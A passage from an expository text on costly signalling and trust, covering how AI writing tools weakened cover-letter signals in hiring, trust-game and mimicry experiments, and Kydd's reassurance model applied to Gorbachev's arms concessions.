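Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the introduction of the website's own writing tool. They used 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023, and measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between the letter and the job post. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool. About one application in 170 led to an offer, which helps explain how a minute or two of writing could be a meaningful cost. If a job pays around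 $100, an application is worth less than a dollar on average, so few people will spend long on one they don't expect to win.

Using the tool raised the tailoring score of letters by 1.3 standard deviations, and freelancers submitted more than three-quarters of the letters within a minute of clicking the button. Freelancers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most. In Spence's terms, the tool reduced the cost of the signal most for the people who had found it hardest to produce.

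After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. The table of falling costs would lead us to expect this, because employers who can't tell which letters are imitations have to give less weight to all of them, including those whose writers did the work themselves. However, some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, since the website recorded only the use of its own tool.

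Employers adjusted within a month. Those who had hired on the site in the previous three months cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, and newcomers cut it by 28%. Few employers hire often enough to learn from their own mistakes in the way Spence's feedback loop describes. Cui and colleagues suggest that people who remembered the old letters noticed the change sooner, while newcomers could have inferred it from the number of polished letters they received.

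The 52% fall comes from comparing one market before and after April 2023, without a second market that lacked the tool for comparison. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the original ChatGPT, a month earlier, so some of the fall may be due to AI tools in general. This makes little difference to the question of whether easier imitation weakens a signal. However, both studies use the same website, so they don't provide independent evidence about job markets elsewhere.

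Employers instead gave 22% more weight to a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site and which the tool couldn't produce. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled, the share completed, or wages. This fits the simulation, in which hires fell by only 1.5% even though different people got the jobs. A reputation takes time to build, so relying on it favours established freelancers over newcomers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the basic facts employers can see, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

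### When the tool helps experts more

Making letters easier to write doesn't have to make them less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) argue in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that the effect of AI depends on who gains most from it. Suppose experts write pitches worth 6 points and novices write pitches worth 4. If AI adds 2 points to the novices' pitches and nothing to the experts', an evaluator can no longer tell them apart. If it adds 3 points to the experts' pitches and 1 to the novices', the gap doubles and they become easier to tell apart.

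Their model treats the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI, and random noise. Everyone makes the same effort in equilibrium, so effort doesn't help the evaluator. Let *V*, *B* and *N* be the variances of expertise, boost and noise, which measure how much each one differs between people. Let *C* be the covariance of expertise and boost, which is positive if experts tend to gain more. The share of the variance in expertise that an evaluator can read from the pitch is then

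*V*/(*V* + *N*) without AI, and (*V* + *C*)²/[*V*(*V* + *B* + *N* + 2*C*)] with it.

If *V* and *N* are 1 and *B* is 2, the share is a half without AI. With AI, it falls to a quarter if the boost is unrelated to expertise, because differences in how well people use the tool then add noise. It rises to two-thirds if *C* is 1. In this example, AI improves the evaluator's judgement only if *C* is above about 0.62, so a slight advantage for experts isn't enough.

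*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments run in the spring and summer of 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators recruited online. Some writers were job applicants with experience in either data science or management consulting. Others were entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education. Each wrote pitches for the field they knew and for the one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it. Evaluators with experience in the field knew whether ChatGPT had been available and estimated how likely the writer was to be an expert.

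ChatGPT made the pitches better and more alike. Screening errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on how Cowgill and colleagues measured them. Evaluators estimated on average that 45% of the writers were experts, with or without ChatGPT, when the true share was 50%, but with ChatGPT they were less able to tell which writers those were. They were also willing to pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or a market study. On average, the tool helped novices slightly more than experts (covariance −0.012), though the evidence for this was weak (*p* = 0.07).

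The average combines two groups whose covariances had opposite signs. Among writers from English-speaking countries the covariance was −0.034, so the tool helped novices more. Among writers from other countries it was +0.056, so the tool helped experts more, perhaps because they knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to direct ChatGPT well. Access to ChatGPT made evaluators significantly more accurate about this second group on one of the two measures of error. The other measure also showed an improvement, but it was not statistically significant.

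However, the evaluators had little accuracy to lose. Over the whole experiment, when they put the chance that a writer was an expert above 80%, the writer was an expert 54% of the time. Experts received such an estimate about 1.2 times as often as novices, a likelihood ratio close to that of the claims in Kawagoe and Takizawa's experiment. Answering 50% every time would have given the evaluators a smaller average squared error (0.25, compared with 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it). The experiment is therefore good evidence of how AI changes the pitches, but weaker evidence of how much information employers lose when letters have been useful to them, as they were on Freelancer.com.

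### Adding a signal that is harder to fake

When Cowgill and colleagues asked evaluators of job applicants what they would use instead of text, the most common answer was an interview. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models this kind of response. An applicant can produce a piece of writing and can also do something like a supervised work trial. AI help is on sale for the writing but not for the trial. Able applicants have an advantage in both, but a larger one in the trial. The evaluator can offer only a limited amount of trial time.

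An example that fits the model's assumptions shows how the two signals combine. Suppose that passing for an able applicant is worth 10, and that the longest trial on offer costs a weak applicant 4 in effort and an able one 1. A weak applicant would still gain 6 by imitating, so able applicants have to add enough writing to cost an imitator another 6. Without AI, each unit of writing quality costs weak applicants 2 and able ones 1, so three units are enough. These cost the able applicant 3, which brings the total to 4 with the trial.

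AI then cuts the cost of a unit to 0.75 for weak applicants and 0.5 for able ones, leaving aside the price of the tool. Able applicants now need eight units, which cost them 4, or 5 including the tool. The evaluator learns the same thing as before, but able applicants are worse off, even though each unit of writing costs them half as much. Vaccari proves that this can happen in the general model. Easier imitation raises the standard that able applicants need to reach, and the extra work can outweigh the savings.

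A longer trial removes the problem. If the trial costs a weak applicant 10, it deters imitation without any writing, and it costs an able applicant 2.5. But the evaluator pays for the longer trial and ignores the effort it saves applicants, so may make it too short.

When trial time is short and writing is easy to imitate, standing out may take able applicants more effort than it is worth. Able and weak applicants then submit the same work and get the same assessment. This can last only if applicants already use all the trial time on offer, because otherwise an able applicant could prove their ability by working slightly longer. Offering more trial time can end this full pooling but still leave partial pooling, in which some weak applicants match the able ones and the rest submit only the basic work.

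Extra trial time sometimes reduces what the evaluator learns, because the company that sells the AI tool responds to it. The company may have been selling to able applicants, who bought help to reach the standard that set them apart. With more trial time, able applicants need less writing to stand out, and the company can earn more by redesigning and repricing the tool for weak applicants who want their work to look like everyone else's.

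## Why trustworthiness is harder to signal than ability

In Spence's model, able and less able applicants gain the same amount from being taken for able. In the trust game, a dishonest trustee gains more from being trusted (T − P = 15) than an honest one does (R − P = 5).

A certificate that costs everyone the same can't separate honest trustees from dishonest ones, because any price that keeps the dishonest out also keeps the honest out. At a price of 10, only dishonest trustees would want the certificate. A truster who saw one should then stay out, so nobody would buy it. Other payoffs wouldn't help, because the payoff for cheating (T) is greater than the payoff for honouring trust (R) in every trust game. If it weren't, nobody would be tempted to cheat. As long as trustees care only about the money and meet the truster once, the dishonest always gain more from being trusted than the honest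 do.

A signal could still work if it cost dishonest trustees more than three times as much as honest ones. In Spence's model, education costs one type only twice as much as the other, which would not be enough here.

Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues (2012) point out in *Trustworthy by Convention* that people often gain from being trusted whether or not they deserve it, but they don't gain when trust brings only a burden, such as looking after a neighbour's cat. Someone who would neglect the cat has little reason to ask for the job, so offering to do it is some evidence of good faith.

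### Where honesty comes from

Whether an honest trustee can afford to pay more than 15 depends on why they are honest. The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta used the term *trust-warranting properties* for whatever makes a person reliable in a given situation. Gambetta and Hamill (2005) build on their account in a study of taxi drivers. Some of these properties, such as honesty, benevolence and a long time horizon, make a person reliable in many situations. Others are narrower, such as being too busy or too rich to bother robbing a driver. Laziness or fear can also make a person safe to trust where cheating would take energy or courage. Trusters cannot see these properties directly and have to infer them from things they can see.

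Bigoni and colleagues distinguish a trustee's *raw* payoffs, here the money at stake, from *all-in* payoffs, which also include everything else the trustee cares about. The table shows all-in payoffs for five trustees who face the raw payoffs of the trust game. The amounts for guilt and satisfaction are invented.

| Trustee | Honouring trust | Abusing trust | Gain from winning trust |
|---|---|---|---|
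| Cares only about the money | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Would feel guilt worth 12 after cheating | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Has no way to cheat | 10 | – | 5 |
| Takes satisfaction worth 12 in honouring trust | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Expects three rounds with the same truster | 30 | 20 | 25 |

The first trustee would not buy a certificate that costs 16, but the last two would. Those two are honest because honouring trust brings them something extra, which must be worth more than 10 to outweigh the temptation, so their gain is above 15.

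Guilt makes cheating worse without making honesty more rewarding. A trustee who never cheats because they would feel guilty therefore gains only 5 from being trusted, which isn't enough to make the certificate worth buying. Most of the people who kept their promises in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiments may have been like this, whether they disliked disappointing others or breaking their word.

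An honest trustee can send a convincing signal if they expect to deal with the truster again, value honouring trust for its own sake, or find the signal much less costly than a cheat would.

### Expecting to meet again

The legal scholar Eric Posner proposed in 1998 that people follow costly social customs partly to show that they expect long relationships. Critics objected that almost any use of time, money or energy could then count as a signal, which makes the idea hard to test. Przepiorka and Diekmann turned Posner's idea into a precise model, the signalling trust game.

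The trustee is either a long-term or a short-term partner. After a round in which the truster trusts and the trustee honours that trust, the pair plays another round with probability *δ*. If the truster stays out or the trustee cheats, the relationship ends. A pair that always cooperates can expect 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds, so honouring trust is worth R/(1 − *δ*) in total. A short-term partner has a *δ* of 0 and expects one round, worth 10, while a long-term partner has a *δ* of 0.667 and expects three rounds, worth 30.

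A partner will honour trust if R/(1 − *δ*) exceeds T, which with these payoffs requires *δ* above 0.5. A long-term partner is therefore honest out of self-interest.

Before the truster decides, the trustee can spend an amount *c* on a signal. The money is gone whatever happens next. The signal separates the types if

T − P < *c* < R/(1 − *δ*) − P, that is, if 15 < *c* < 25.

The left-hand side is the imitation condition. A short-term partner who spent 16 to win trust would end up with 20 − 16 = 4, which is less than the 5 they could have had without spending anything. The right-hand side is the participation condition. A long-term partner who spent 16 would end up with 14 instead of 5.

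The truster also does better with a long-term partner, receiving 30 instead of 10, which lowers the trust threshold from 0.75 to 0.375. If the prior is below 0.375, trusters stay out unless they see a signal, so long-term partners have a reason to send one. If the prior is above 0.375, trusters trust everybody anyway, so long-term partners have no reason to pay for a signal.

Przepiorka and Diekmann mention several everyday signals of this kind. A dealer selling bad used cars can't afford to offer a three-year guarantee. An employee already looking for another job won't bother to move near the workplace. A company with a poor product gains little by advertising it, since disappointed customers won't buy again.

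### The Oxford experiment

Przepiorka and Diekmann tested the model on 172 students and university employees in Oxford. The probability of meeting a long-term partner was 0.25 in some sessions and 0.5 in others, on either side of the model's threshold. Only trustees knew whether they were long-term or short-term partners. In one half of each session, trustees started every interaction with 20 units of money, worth £4, which they could spend on one of 11 cards priced from 0 to 20 units. The truster saw the card and its price before deciding whether to trust. In the other half there were no cards.

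| | Prior 0.25, no cards | Prior 0.25, cards | Prior 0.5, no cards | Prior 0.5, cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spent by long-term partners | – | 5.78 | – | 3.72 |
| Average spent by short-term partners | – | 2.05 | – | 2.47 |
| Long-term partners who won trust | 33% | 44% | 65% | 52% |
| Short-term partners who won trust | 37% | 29% | 68% | 49% |
| All partners who won trust | 36% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
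| Long-term partners who honoured trust | 93% | 89% | 82% | 88% |
| Short-term partners who honoured trust | 41% | 33% | 39% | 34% |
| Truster's average payoff from trusting | 4.87 | 6.46 | 10.05 | 11.28 |

Long-term partners spent more on cards than short-term ones, and the difference was larger at the lower prior, where long-term partners had more need to stand out. Trusters were more likely to trust when the card was more expensive. At the lower prior, the cards made long-term partners one and a half times as likely as short-term ones to be trusted.

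But the cards did not increase overall trust. At the lower prior, trust barely changed, although the model predicted a rise from zero to 25%. At the higher prior, it fell from 67% to 50%. Przepiorka and Diekmann also found no increase in three further experiments, one in Nizhny Novgorod, Russia, and two in Zurich, all with the lower prior.

Their explanation is that many short-term partners were honest. The model assumed that all of them would cheat, but between 33% and 41% honoured trust, although they had nothing to gain by it. As a result, trusting without a signal at the lower prior earned an average of 4.87, almost as much as the 5 from staying out, whereas it would have earned 0 if they had all cheated. Many trusters were therefore willing to trust without a signal, and once cards existed, a cheap one made them suspicious. According to Przepiorka and Diekmann's regression, a trustee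 with a free card at the lower prior won trust about 24% of the time, compared with 36% when there were no cards. To be trusted as often as when there were no cards, a trustee had to spend about 4 units at the lower prior and about 8 at the higher.

A separate experiment by Przepiorka supports this explanation. The trusters knew they were playing against a computer, which always cheated as a short-term partner and always honoured trust as a long-term one. They took some time to learn, but then being able to see signals made them trust more when the prior was low.

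Outside the laboratory, too, people are sometimes honest with those they don't expect to deal with again. In *Honesty in the City*, Dufwenberg, Feldman and colleagues (2022) studied taxi drivers in Mexico City in a setting that ruled out repeat business and reputation. They found the drivers highly trustworthy, even when passengers haggled over the price, which the researchers had expected to make drivers less honest.

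Long-term partners spent less than 6 on cards on average, although only a card costing more than 15 would have been too expensive for a short-term partner to copy. The regression suggests why. An extra unit spent on a card raised the chance of winning trust by at most 3.4 percentage points. Winning trust was worth 25 to a long-term partner, so the extra unit brought back less than 0.9, and even less for a short-term partner. In the separating equilibrium, trusters ignore every card below a certain price and trust everybody who sends one above it. These trusters responded gradually instead, so spending more did not pay even for long-term partners.

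### Gifts

The Oxford trustees in effect burned their money, since the truster saw the price of the card but didn't receive the money. In *Introducing a Signaling Institution*, Bolle and Kaehler (2007) let trustees give the truster a costly gift instead. They also created the two types differently, by assigning them different payoffs in a single trust game. Honest trustees earned more by honouring trust, and dishonest ones earned more by abusing it. The gift cost more than a dishonest trustee could gain from being trusted, but less than an honest one could gain. The honest trustees' higher payoff for honouring trust stands in for the satisfaction that the trustee in the earlier table takes in doing so.

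Behaviour came fairly close to the model's predictions. When trustworthy people were rarer, more of them sent the gift. Bolle and Kaehler concluded that justified trust could develop on a large scale only where trustees had a way to signal. They also found that trustworthy people who wouldn't pay for the gift were trusted less, much like the Oxford trustees with cheap cards.

Giving the money away can work as a signal where burning it would not. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, model help as a signal of how much the helper values the other person. Suppose an honest trustee values each unit the truster receives at 0.6 of a unit of their own. In the trust game, this trustee prefers honouring trust, worth 10 + 6 = 16, to abusing it, worth 20 − 6 = 14. If the truster stays out, the trustee's payoff is worth 5 + 3 = 8, so winning trust gains the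 trustee 8. This is less than the 15 a selfish trustee gains, so burning money can't separate the two.

A gift of 16 can work as a signal, however. It costs the selfish trustee the full 16, but the caring trustee gets back 60% of it in satisfaction, so the net cost to that trustee is 6.4, which is less than the gain of 8. Any gift between 15 and 20 would work. Barclay and colleagues find that signals have to cost more when the temptation to cheat is greater. They also find that some costly acts can work as signals without benefiting the other person, though in this example that would require a smaller temptation.

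Barclay and colleagues illustrate the idea with Martu women, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert. After a hunt, the women share the meat so that everyone present gets about the same amount, and the best hunters give away the largest share of their catch. Women who share generously tend to hunt with other generous women. The women say the main reward is the trust and happiness of living in a close group, where a mother can leave her children with a friend while she hunts.

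Cheap gifts are much less informative. *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts* (Danese and Mittone, 2022) begins with the Germanic custom of sealing a contract by handing over a glove or a coin. In the experiment, 120 students in Trento played 20 rounds of a trust game in which the truster could send up to 10 points, which the experimenter doubled. In some versions, the trustee could first give the truster an eraser, a pencil sharpener, a sweet, a rubber band or a Monopoly banknote. Trustees usually gave something when they could.

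Among strangers who changed partners every round, trusters who received a token sent about 1.2 points more than those who didn't. But trustees who gave tokens returned no more than other trustees, and in about a third of cases the token seems to have been used as bait. A rubber band costs honest and dishonest people the same few cents, so under Spence's conditions we would expect both to send one. Trust between strangers declined over the 20 rounds, perhaps because trusters worked this out.

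Danese and Mittone also tried to make one token more meaningful by having students vote on which would be the most popular choice. Half of them picked the Monopoly banknote. Trustees then sent it less often, but trusters who received it did not send significantly more points than other trusters did.

Keeping the same partner mattered far more. Without tokens, trusters sent an average of 5.9 points to a partner they would meet in every round and 2.1 to strangers, and the fixed partners returned more than the trusters had sent. Tokens made no significant difference between fixed partners. Unlike in Oxford, both players knew they would meet again, so neither had to prove it.

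### Signs that are hard to copy

Honest people who don't expect to meet the truster again, and whose only reason not to cheat is guilt, need a signal that is easy for them to send and hard for a cheat. Taxi drivers in dangerous cities look for such signals every day. At least 250 minicab drivers were murdered in New York between 1990 and May 2002, many of them by robbers, and in Belfast terrorists sometimes posed as passengers. Gambetta and Hamill model the driver's problem as a trust game. A driver who picks up a passenger gains 3 if the passenger behaves and loses 3 if not. A good passenger gains 2 from the ride and a bad one gains 4 by exploiting the driver, so a bad passenger would go to more trouble than a good one to be picked up.

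Genuine passengers learn that drivers avoid dark alleys, so they wait at well-lit corners. Robbers learn this too and wait there. Gambetta and Hamill call people who copy the signs of a type they don't belong to *mimics*. A driver must therefore decide both whether to trust the passenger and whether to trust the signs. As Cook explains in *Trust in Society*, Bacharach and Gambetta called the second question the "secondary problem of trust" and regarded it as the central one.

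According to Gambetta and Hamill's *Streetwise*, taxi drivers look for signs of trustworthiness that an impostor would find hard to copy. Giving the dispatcher a home address, for example, would cost a genuine passenger nothing but might lead the police to a robber. The extra cost to the robber could easily be more than three times the cost to anyone else, because it arises only if the passenger commits a crime.

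A convincing smile may be another such sign. In *Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities* (2011), Centorrino, Djemai and colleagues asked 84 trustees to record short videos that would persuade a stranger to send them money. The experimenters didn't mention smiling. They tripled any money sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. Viewers were more likely to send money to trustees whose smiles they rated as genuine, and those trustees returned more on average.

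People can't easily produce a genuine-looking smile on demand, and Centorrino and colleagues found that it was harder for less honest trustees. Trustees playing for larger sums also smiled more convincingly, which suggests that effort helps. A convincing smile therefore reflected both the trustee's character and how much money they had to share.

### How much mimicry to expect

When honest people have no practical way to signal their honesty, whoever is deciding whether to trust them can spend resources on checking instead. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, models a person or authority that can check whether somebody is a mimic. The employer in Spence's model can't check, so able workers get an education to stand out. In Fearon's model, honest people do nothing special, and the mimics and the checker respond to each other's choices.

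Take again a group of 60 honest and 40 dishonest trustees. The honest ones show some sign of honesty at no cost, and dishonest ones can copy it with an effort that varies from person to person. Suppose a check costs the truster 2 and exposes four out of five mimics. Trusting a mimic leaves the truster with −10 instead of 5, a loss of 15. Checking a mimic therefore saves the truster 12 on average, and a check is worth its cost if more than one in six of those who show the sign are mimics. In general, the critical share of mimics is

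*d*/[*l*(1 − *p*)],

where *d* is the cost of a check, *l* the loss from an undetected mimic and *p* the probability that a mimic passes the check.

If more than one in six of the trustees who show the sign were mimics, the truster would check everybody and mimicry would no longer be worthwhile. If fewer were, the truster would stop checking and more trustees would mimic. The process settles with 12 mimics among the 72 trustees who show the sign. The posterior probability that a trustee with the sign is trustworthy is then 0.83, so trusting is worthwhile. The partial pooling equilibrium in the first section, which had no checks, had 20 mimics.

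The mimics' gain does not appear in the formula. Suppose the effort of copying the sign is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across the 40 dishonest trustees, and a mimic loses 5 if caught. The truster then checks 75% of those who show the sign. If the gain from passing doubled from 15 to 30, the truster would check 96% of them and there would still be 12 mimics. If the truster's loss from an undetected mimic rose from 15 to 40 instead, the number of mimics would fall to 4.

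Mimicry can therefore be rare even when the stakes are high. Fearon suggests this may explain why few Tutsi seem to have tried to pass as Hutu during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, where the killers checked identity cards at roadblocks. He stresses that nobody knows how many tried.

These results hold when the checker examines only some people. If checks are too expensive or there are too few potential mimics, the checker never checks, and mimicry rises with the gain from it. Mimicry also rises with the gain when mimics have a fair chance of passing a check, because some will then try even if the checker examines everybody. Unlike Fearon's checker, a truster can also stay out.

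The truster would do even better by promising in advance to check everyone. No mimic would then try, and the truster would spend 2 per person, compared with an average loss of 2.5 from checking only some. But with no mimics left, checking would look like a waste of money, and the truster would be tempted to stop. Fearon notes that a liquor store owner may want a rule that staff check every customer's identity card, because staff who decided case by case would check too few.

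The model also assumes that checkers know how accurate their checks are. Trusters find out when their trustees cheat them, but a successful mimic usually leaves no trace, so checkers may overestimate their accuracy and check too little.

### When incentives change

A check or a signal can reveal only the incentives that exist when it is made. Suppose a long-term partner in the signalling trust game spends 16 on a signal, wins the truster's trust, and then learns they must move abroad. *δ* drops from 0.667 to 0, so honouring trust is now worth 10 and abusing it 20. The 16 is already spent, so it doesn't affect the choice. The signal was accurate when the partner sent it, but the truster still loses. A better offer elsewhere could have the same effect on the employee who moved near the workplace. If the temptation T rose from 20 to more than 30, even a partner who expected three more rounds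 would do better to leave.

*Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2009) reports an experiment with 240 participants. In each round, an investor could hand money to an allocator, who either split the proceeds or kept them all. Pairs changed every round. In some sessions, investors could see what their allocator had done the last time somebody invested. This increased cooperation substantially, whereas messages about what the allocator intended to do had little effect. The benefit disappeared in the final round, because allocators knew that no later investor would see what they did. A good record was therefore evidence only of how allocators behaved when it affected their next deal.

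Barclay and colleagues similarly argue that how much people value each other can change. Friendships cool, new conflicts arise, and a person about to leave a group has less reason to care about its members. People who rely on others therefore have to keep reassessing them, however costly the original signal was.

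## How rivals reassure each other

In the trust game, one player risks being exploited and the other has to show that it can be trusted. Two rival states each face both problems. Each would gladly cut its arms if the other did the same, but fears that the other would take advantage. A state that arms for its own safety alarms its rival, which arms in turn, so two states with no wish to attack can end up in an arms race. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*. Costless assurances help little, since a state planning an attack would give them too. According to *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013), slight doubts about whether exploiting the other side would be worthwhile can prevent cooperation even between states that trust each other, and talks often fail to restore it.

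The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied costly concessions. His central result, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take larger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are.

### The reassurance game

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of the model from Kydd's 2005 book in which both sides move at once. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. In each of two rounds, the players choose whether to cooperate, for example by cutting arms, or to defect. After the first round, each sees what the other did. The table gives the second-round payoffs in points, each worth about 33 cents in Yoder and Haynes's experiment.

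| Type of player | Both cooperate | Player defects, rival cooperates | Both defect | Player cooperates, rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Betrayal hurts both types equally, but only the hostile type would rather betray a cooperator than cooperate in return. First-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by *α*, which measures how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second.

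A hostile player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the rival does. A benign player gets one point more by cooperating if the rival cooperates, and one point less if the rival defects. In the last round, a benign player therefore cooperates only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to cooperate. If the last round is the only one, and each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is benign, two benign players will both defect.

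A first round can change this. Suppose benign players open with a concession and hostile players do not, and benign players cooperate in the second round only if both sides conceded. Winning a benign rival's trust then raises either type's payoff from 1 point to 3. A benign player gains this through mutual cooperation, and a hostile player by betraying the rival. If the rival is benign with prior probability *t*, the average gain is 2*t*.

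The concession costs the two types different amounts. A hostile player gives up *α* for certain. A benign player gains *α* if the rival is benign too and loses *α* if the rival is hostile, an average loss of *α*(1 − 2*t*). The concession therefore separates the types if

*α*(1 − 2*t*) < 2*t* < *α*.

The left-hand part is the participation condition and the right-hand part is the imitation condition. With a prior of one in three, both hold when *α* is between 0.67 and 2. In the one-sided trust game, the dishonest trustee had more to gain from being trusted than the honest one. Here the gains are equal, so the difference in cost is enough to separate the two types.

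### How large the first concession should be

If the first round has stakes of 0.6 and the prior is still one in three, a hostile player can give up 0.6 now to gain 0.67 on average later, so it has reason to copy the concession. The result is partial pooling, in which two in five hostile players concede and a concession raises the probability that a rival is benign only from 0.33 to 0.56. With first-round stakes of 2.5, a benign player that conceded would lose 0.83 on average in the first round to gain 0.67 in the second, so nobody concedes. Between these extremes, a benign player that meets a hostile one loses the first round but learns whom it is facing, and can protect itself in the second round, when more is at stake.

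If the prior is above one half, benign players will cooperate in the second round even if they learn nothing from the first. Hostile players can then cooperate while the stakes are low and defect when they rise.

Rearranging the two conditions shows how much risk each type will run for a given concession.

| Stakes of the first round (*α*) | A benign player concedes if the chance of a hostile rival is below | A hostile player copies the concession if that chance is below |
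|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 75% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | never copies |

The benign player accepts the larger risk in every row, which illustrates Kydd's result. A concession separates the types when the chance that the rival is hostile lies between the two figures. Since they always differ, some concession will work at any level of mistrust, and Kydd concluded that benign states can always find one.

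*Offensive realists*, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, reply that the right concession may be impossible to find in practice. The arithmetic partly supports them. At a prior of one in three, any stakes between 0.67 and 2 will work. At one in ten, the stakes must be between 0.2 and 0.25, so a government would have to judge both the importance of the concession and its rival's suspicion very precisely.

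### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In 1981 President Reagan said publicly that Soviet leaders claimed the right to lie and cheat. In 1988, standing in Red Square with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, he said that he no longer regarded the Soviet Union as an evil empire. Kydd argues that Reagan changed his mind because Gorbachev had done several things that an expansionist leader would not have done.

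Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The treaty, which Gassert, Geiger and Wentker call a milestone in nuclear disarmament, eliminated a whole class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-20s that threatened Western Europe. Giving up the SS-20s would have deprived an expansionist Soviet government of a means of intimidating America's allies, but one that wanted only security could spare them because it kept the long-range missiles that deterred an attack. Kydd regards the treaty as the first important costly signal of the period.

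The Soviet Union withdrew its army from Afghanistan, which it had invaded in 1979. This meant giving up a conquest, but the war was going badly, and an expansionist government might also have abandoned it. The withdrawal alone was therefore weak evidence that the Soviet Union was not expansionist.

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces without asking for anything in return. The World Socialist Movement's *The Gorbachev Cuts* lists 500,000 troops, 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft, all to be cut within two years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, the plan would remove about a tenth of the Soviet troops stationed in Eastern Europe but more than 40% of the tank divisions, along with assault landing and crossing units. The choice of units mattered as much as the totals,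 because an army needs these units far more to invade its neighbours than to defend itself.

The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* was more doubtful. The Soviet Union had about 5.1 million people under arms, and after the cut it would still have more than twice as many as the United States. A shrinking pool of recruits already made a force of that size hard to maintain. The effect would also depend on whether the army disbanded combat or construction units. In the model, a state that is about to lose troops anyway gives up little by promising to cut them, so hostile and benign states might both make the promise.

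In 1989 the Soviet Union let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. An expansionist government would have lost the territory from which it could attack the West, and could have recovered it only by force. Of the four concessions, this one gave up the most and was the hardest to reverse.

Suppose each of these four concessions was twice as likely to come from a benign Soviet Union as from a hostile one. If they were independent evidence, their combined likelihood ratio would be 16, which would raise a sceptic's probability that the Soviet Union was benign from 0.1 to 0.64. But if a failing economy would have forced even a hostile government to make all four, together they would count for little more than a single concession. The largest concession came last, which fits the model, but Kydd didn't offer the history as a test, and almost any course of events is consistent with some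 equilibrium of some game of this kind.

### The model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. Each person played between 24 and 43 games, with a new random partner every time. The computer made each player benign with a probability of one third, one half or two thirds, and both players knew the probability. The stakes of the first round varied from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and said how confident they were. A correct guess earned $0.50.

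The signals worked as Kydd described. Hostile players cooperated much less in the first round once the stakes rose above 0.2, while benign players kept cooperating at about the same rate until the stakes passed 0.6. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the concessions at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. A concession raised other players' trust more when the stakes were higher. Two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

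Benign pairs cooperated far less often than the model predicts. It predicts that all of them would cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of prior and stakes. Averaged over the three priors, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40%. With a prior of two thirds, it reached 54%. With a prior of one third, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes, although in the model the right concession can overcome any level of mistrust.

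These figures are for pairs, so they look worse than the individual choices behind them. If two players decide independently and each cooperates 73.5% of the time, both cooperate only 54% of the time.

Excessive caution explains part of the shortfall. Benign players defected in the first round 43% of the time even when conceding would have earned them more, given how others actually played. With a prior of two thirds and stakes of 0.6, for example, conceding earned $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. Players who defected in such situations also learned less from a partner's concession. Their trust rose by 0.19 on average and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 0.25 and 79% among those who had conceded. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a habit of some people and not, as offensive realists hold, a rational response that the situation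 forces on everyone.

A few such people can make caution sensible for the rest. If benign players always cooperate in the second round, a benign player does better by cooperating when the partner is more than one-half likely to be benign. If they cooperate only three times in four, that threshold rises to two thirds.

Students playing for about a dollar may reason less carefully than governments do. But the players understood the rules, knew the exact priors and could see the stakes of every concession, which no government can. Yoder and Haynes also chose fairly high priors because, in an earlier trial with a prior of one third, players had cooperated far less than predicted.

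### Receivers who disagree about the cost

The payoff table showed the students what a concession would have cost a hostile player. Outside the laboratory, receivers have to estimate that cost. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) argue in *The Price of Peace* that these estimates depend on what receivers already believe. People tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and look for faults in information that doesn't, which psychologists call *motivated scepticism*.

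Survey experiments with members of the American public examined reactions to the 2015 agreement under which Iran limited its nuclear programme. Iran's concessions increased trust on average. But the people who changed their minds most were those who needed reassurance least, so opinions moved further apart.

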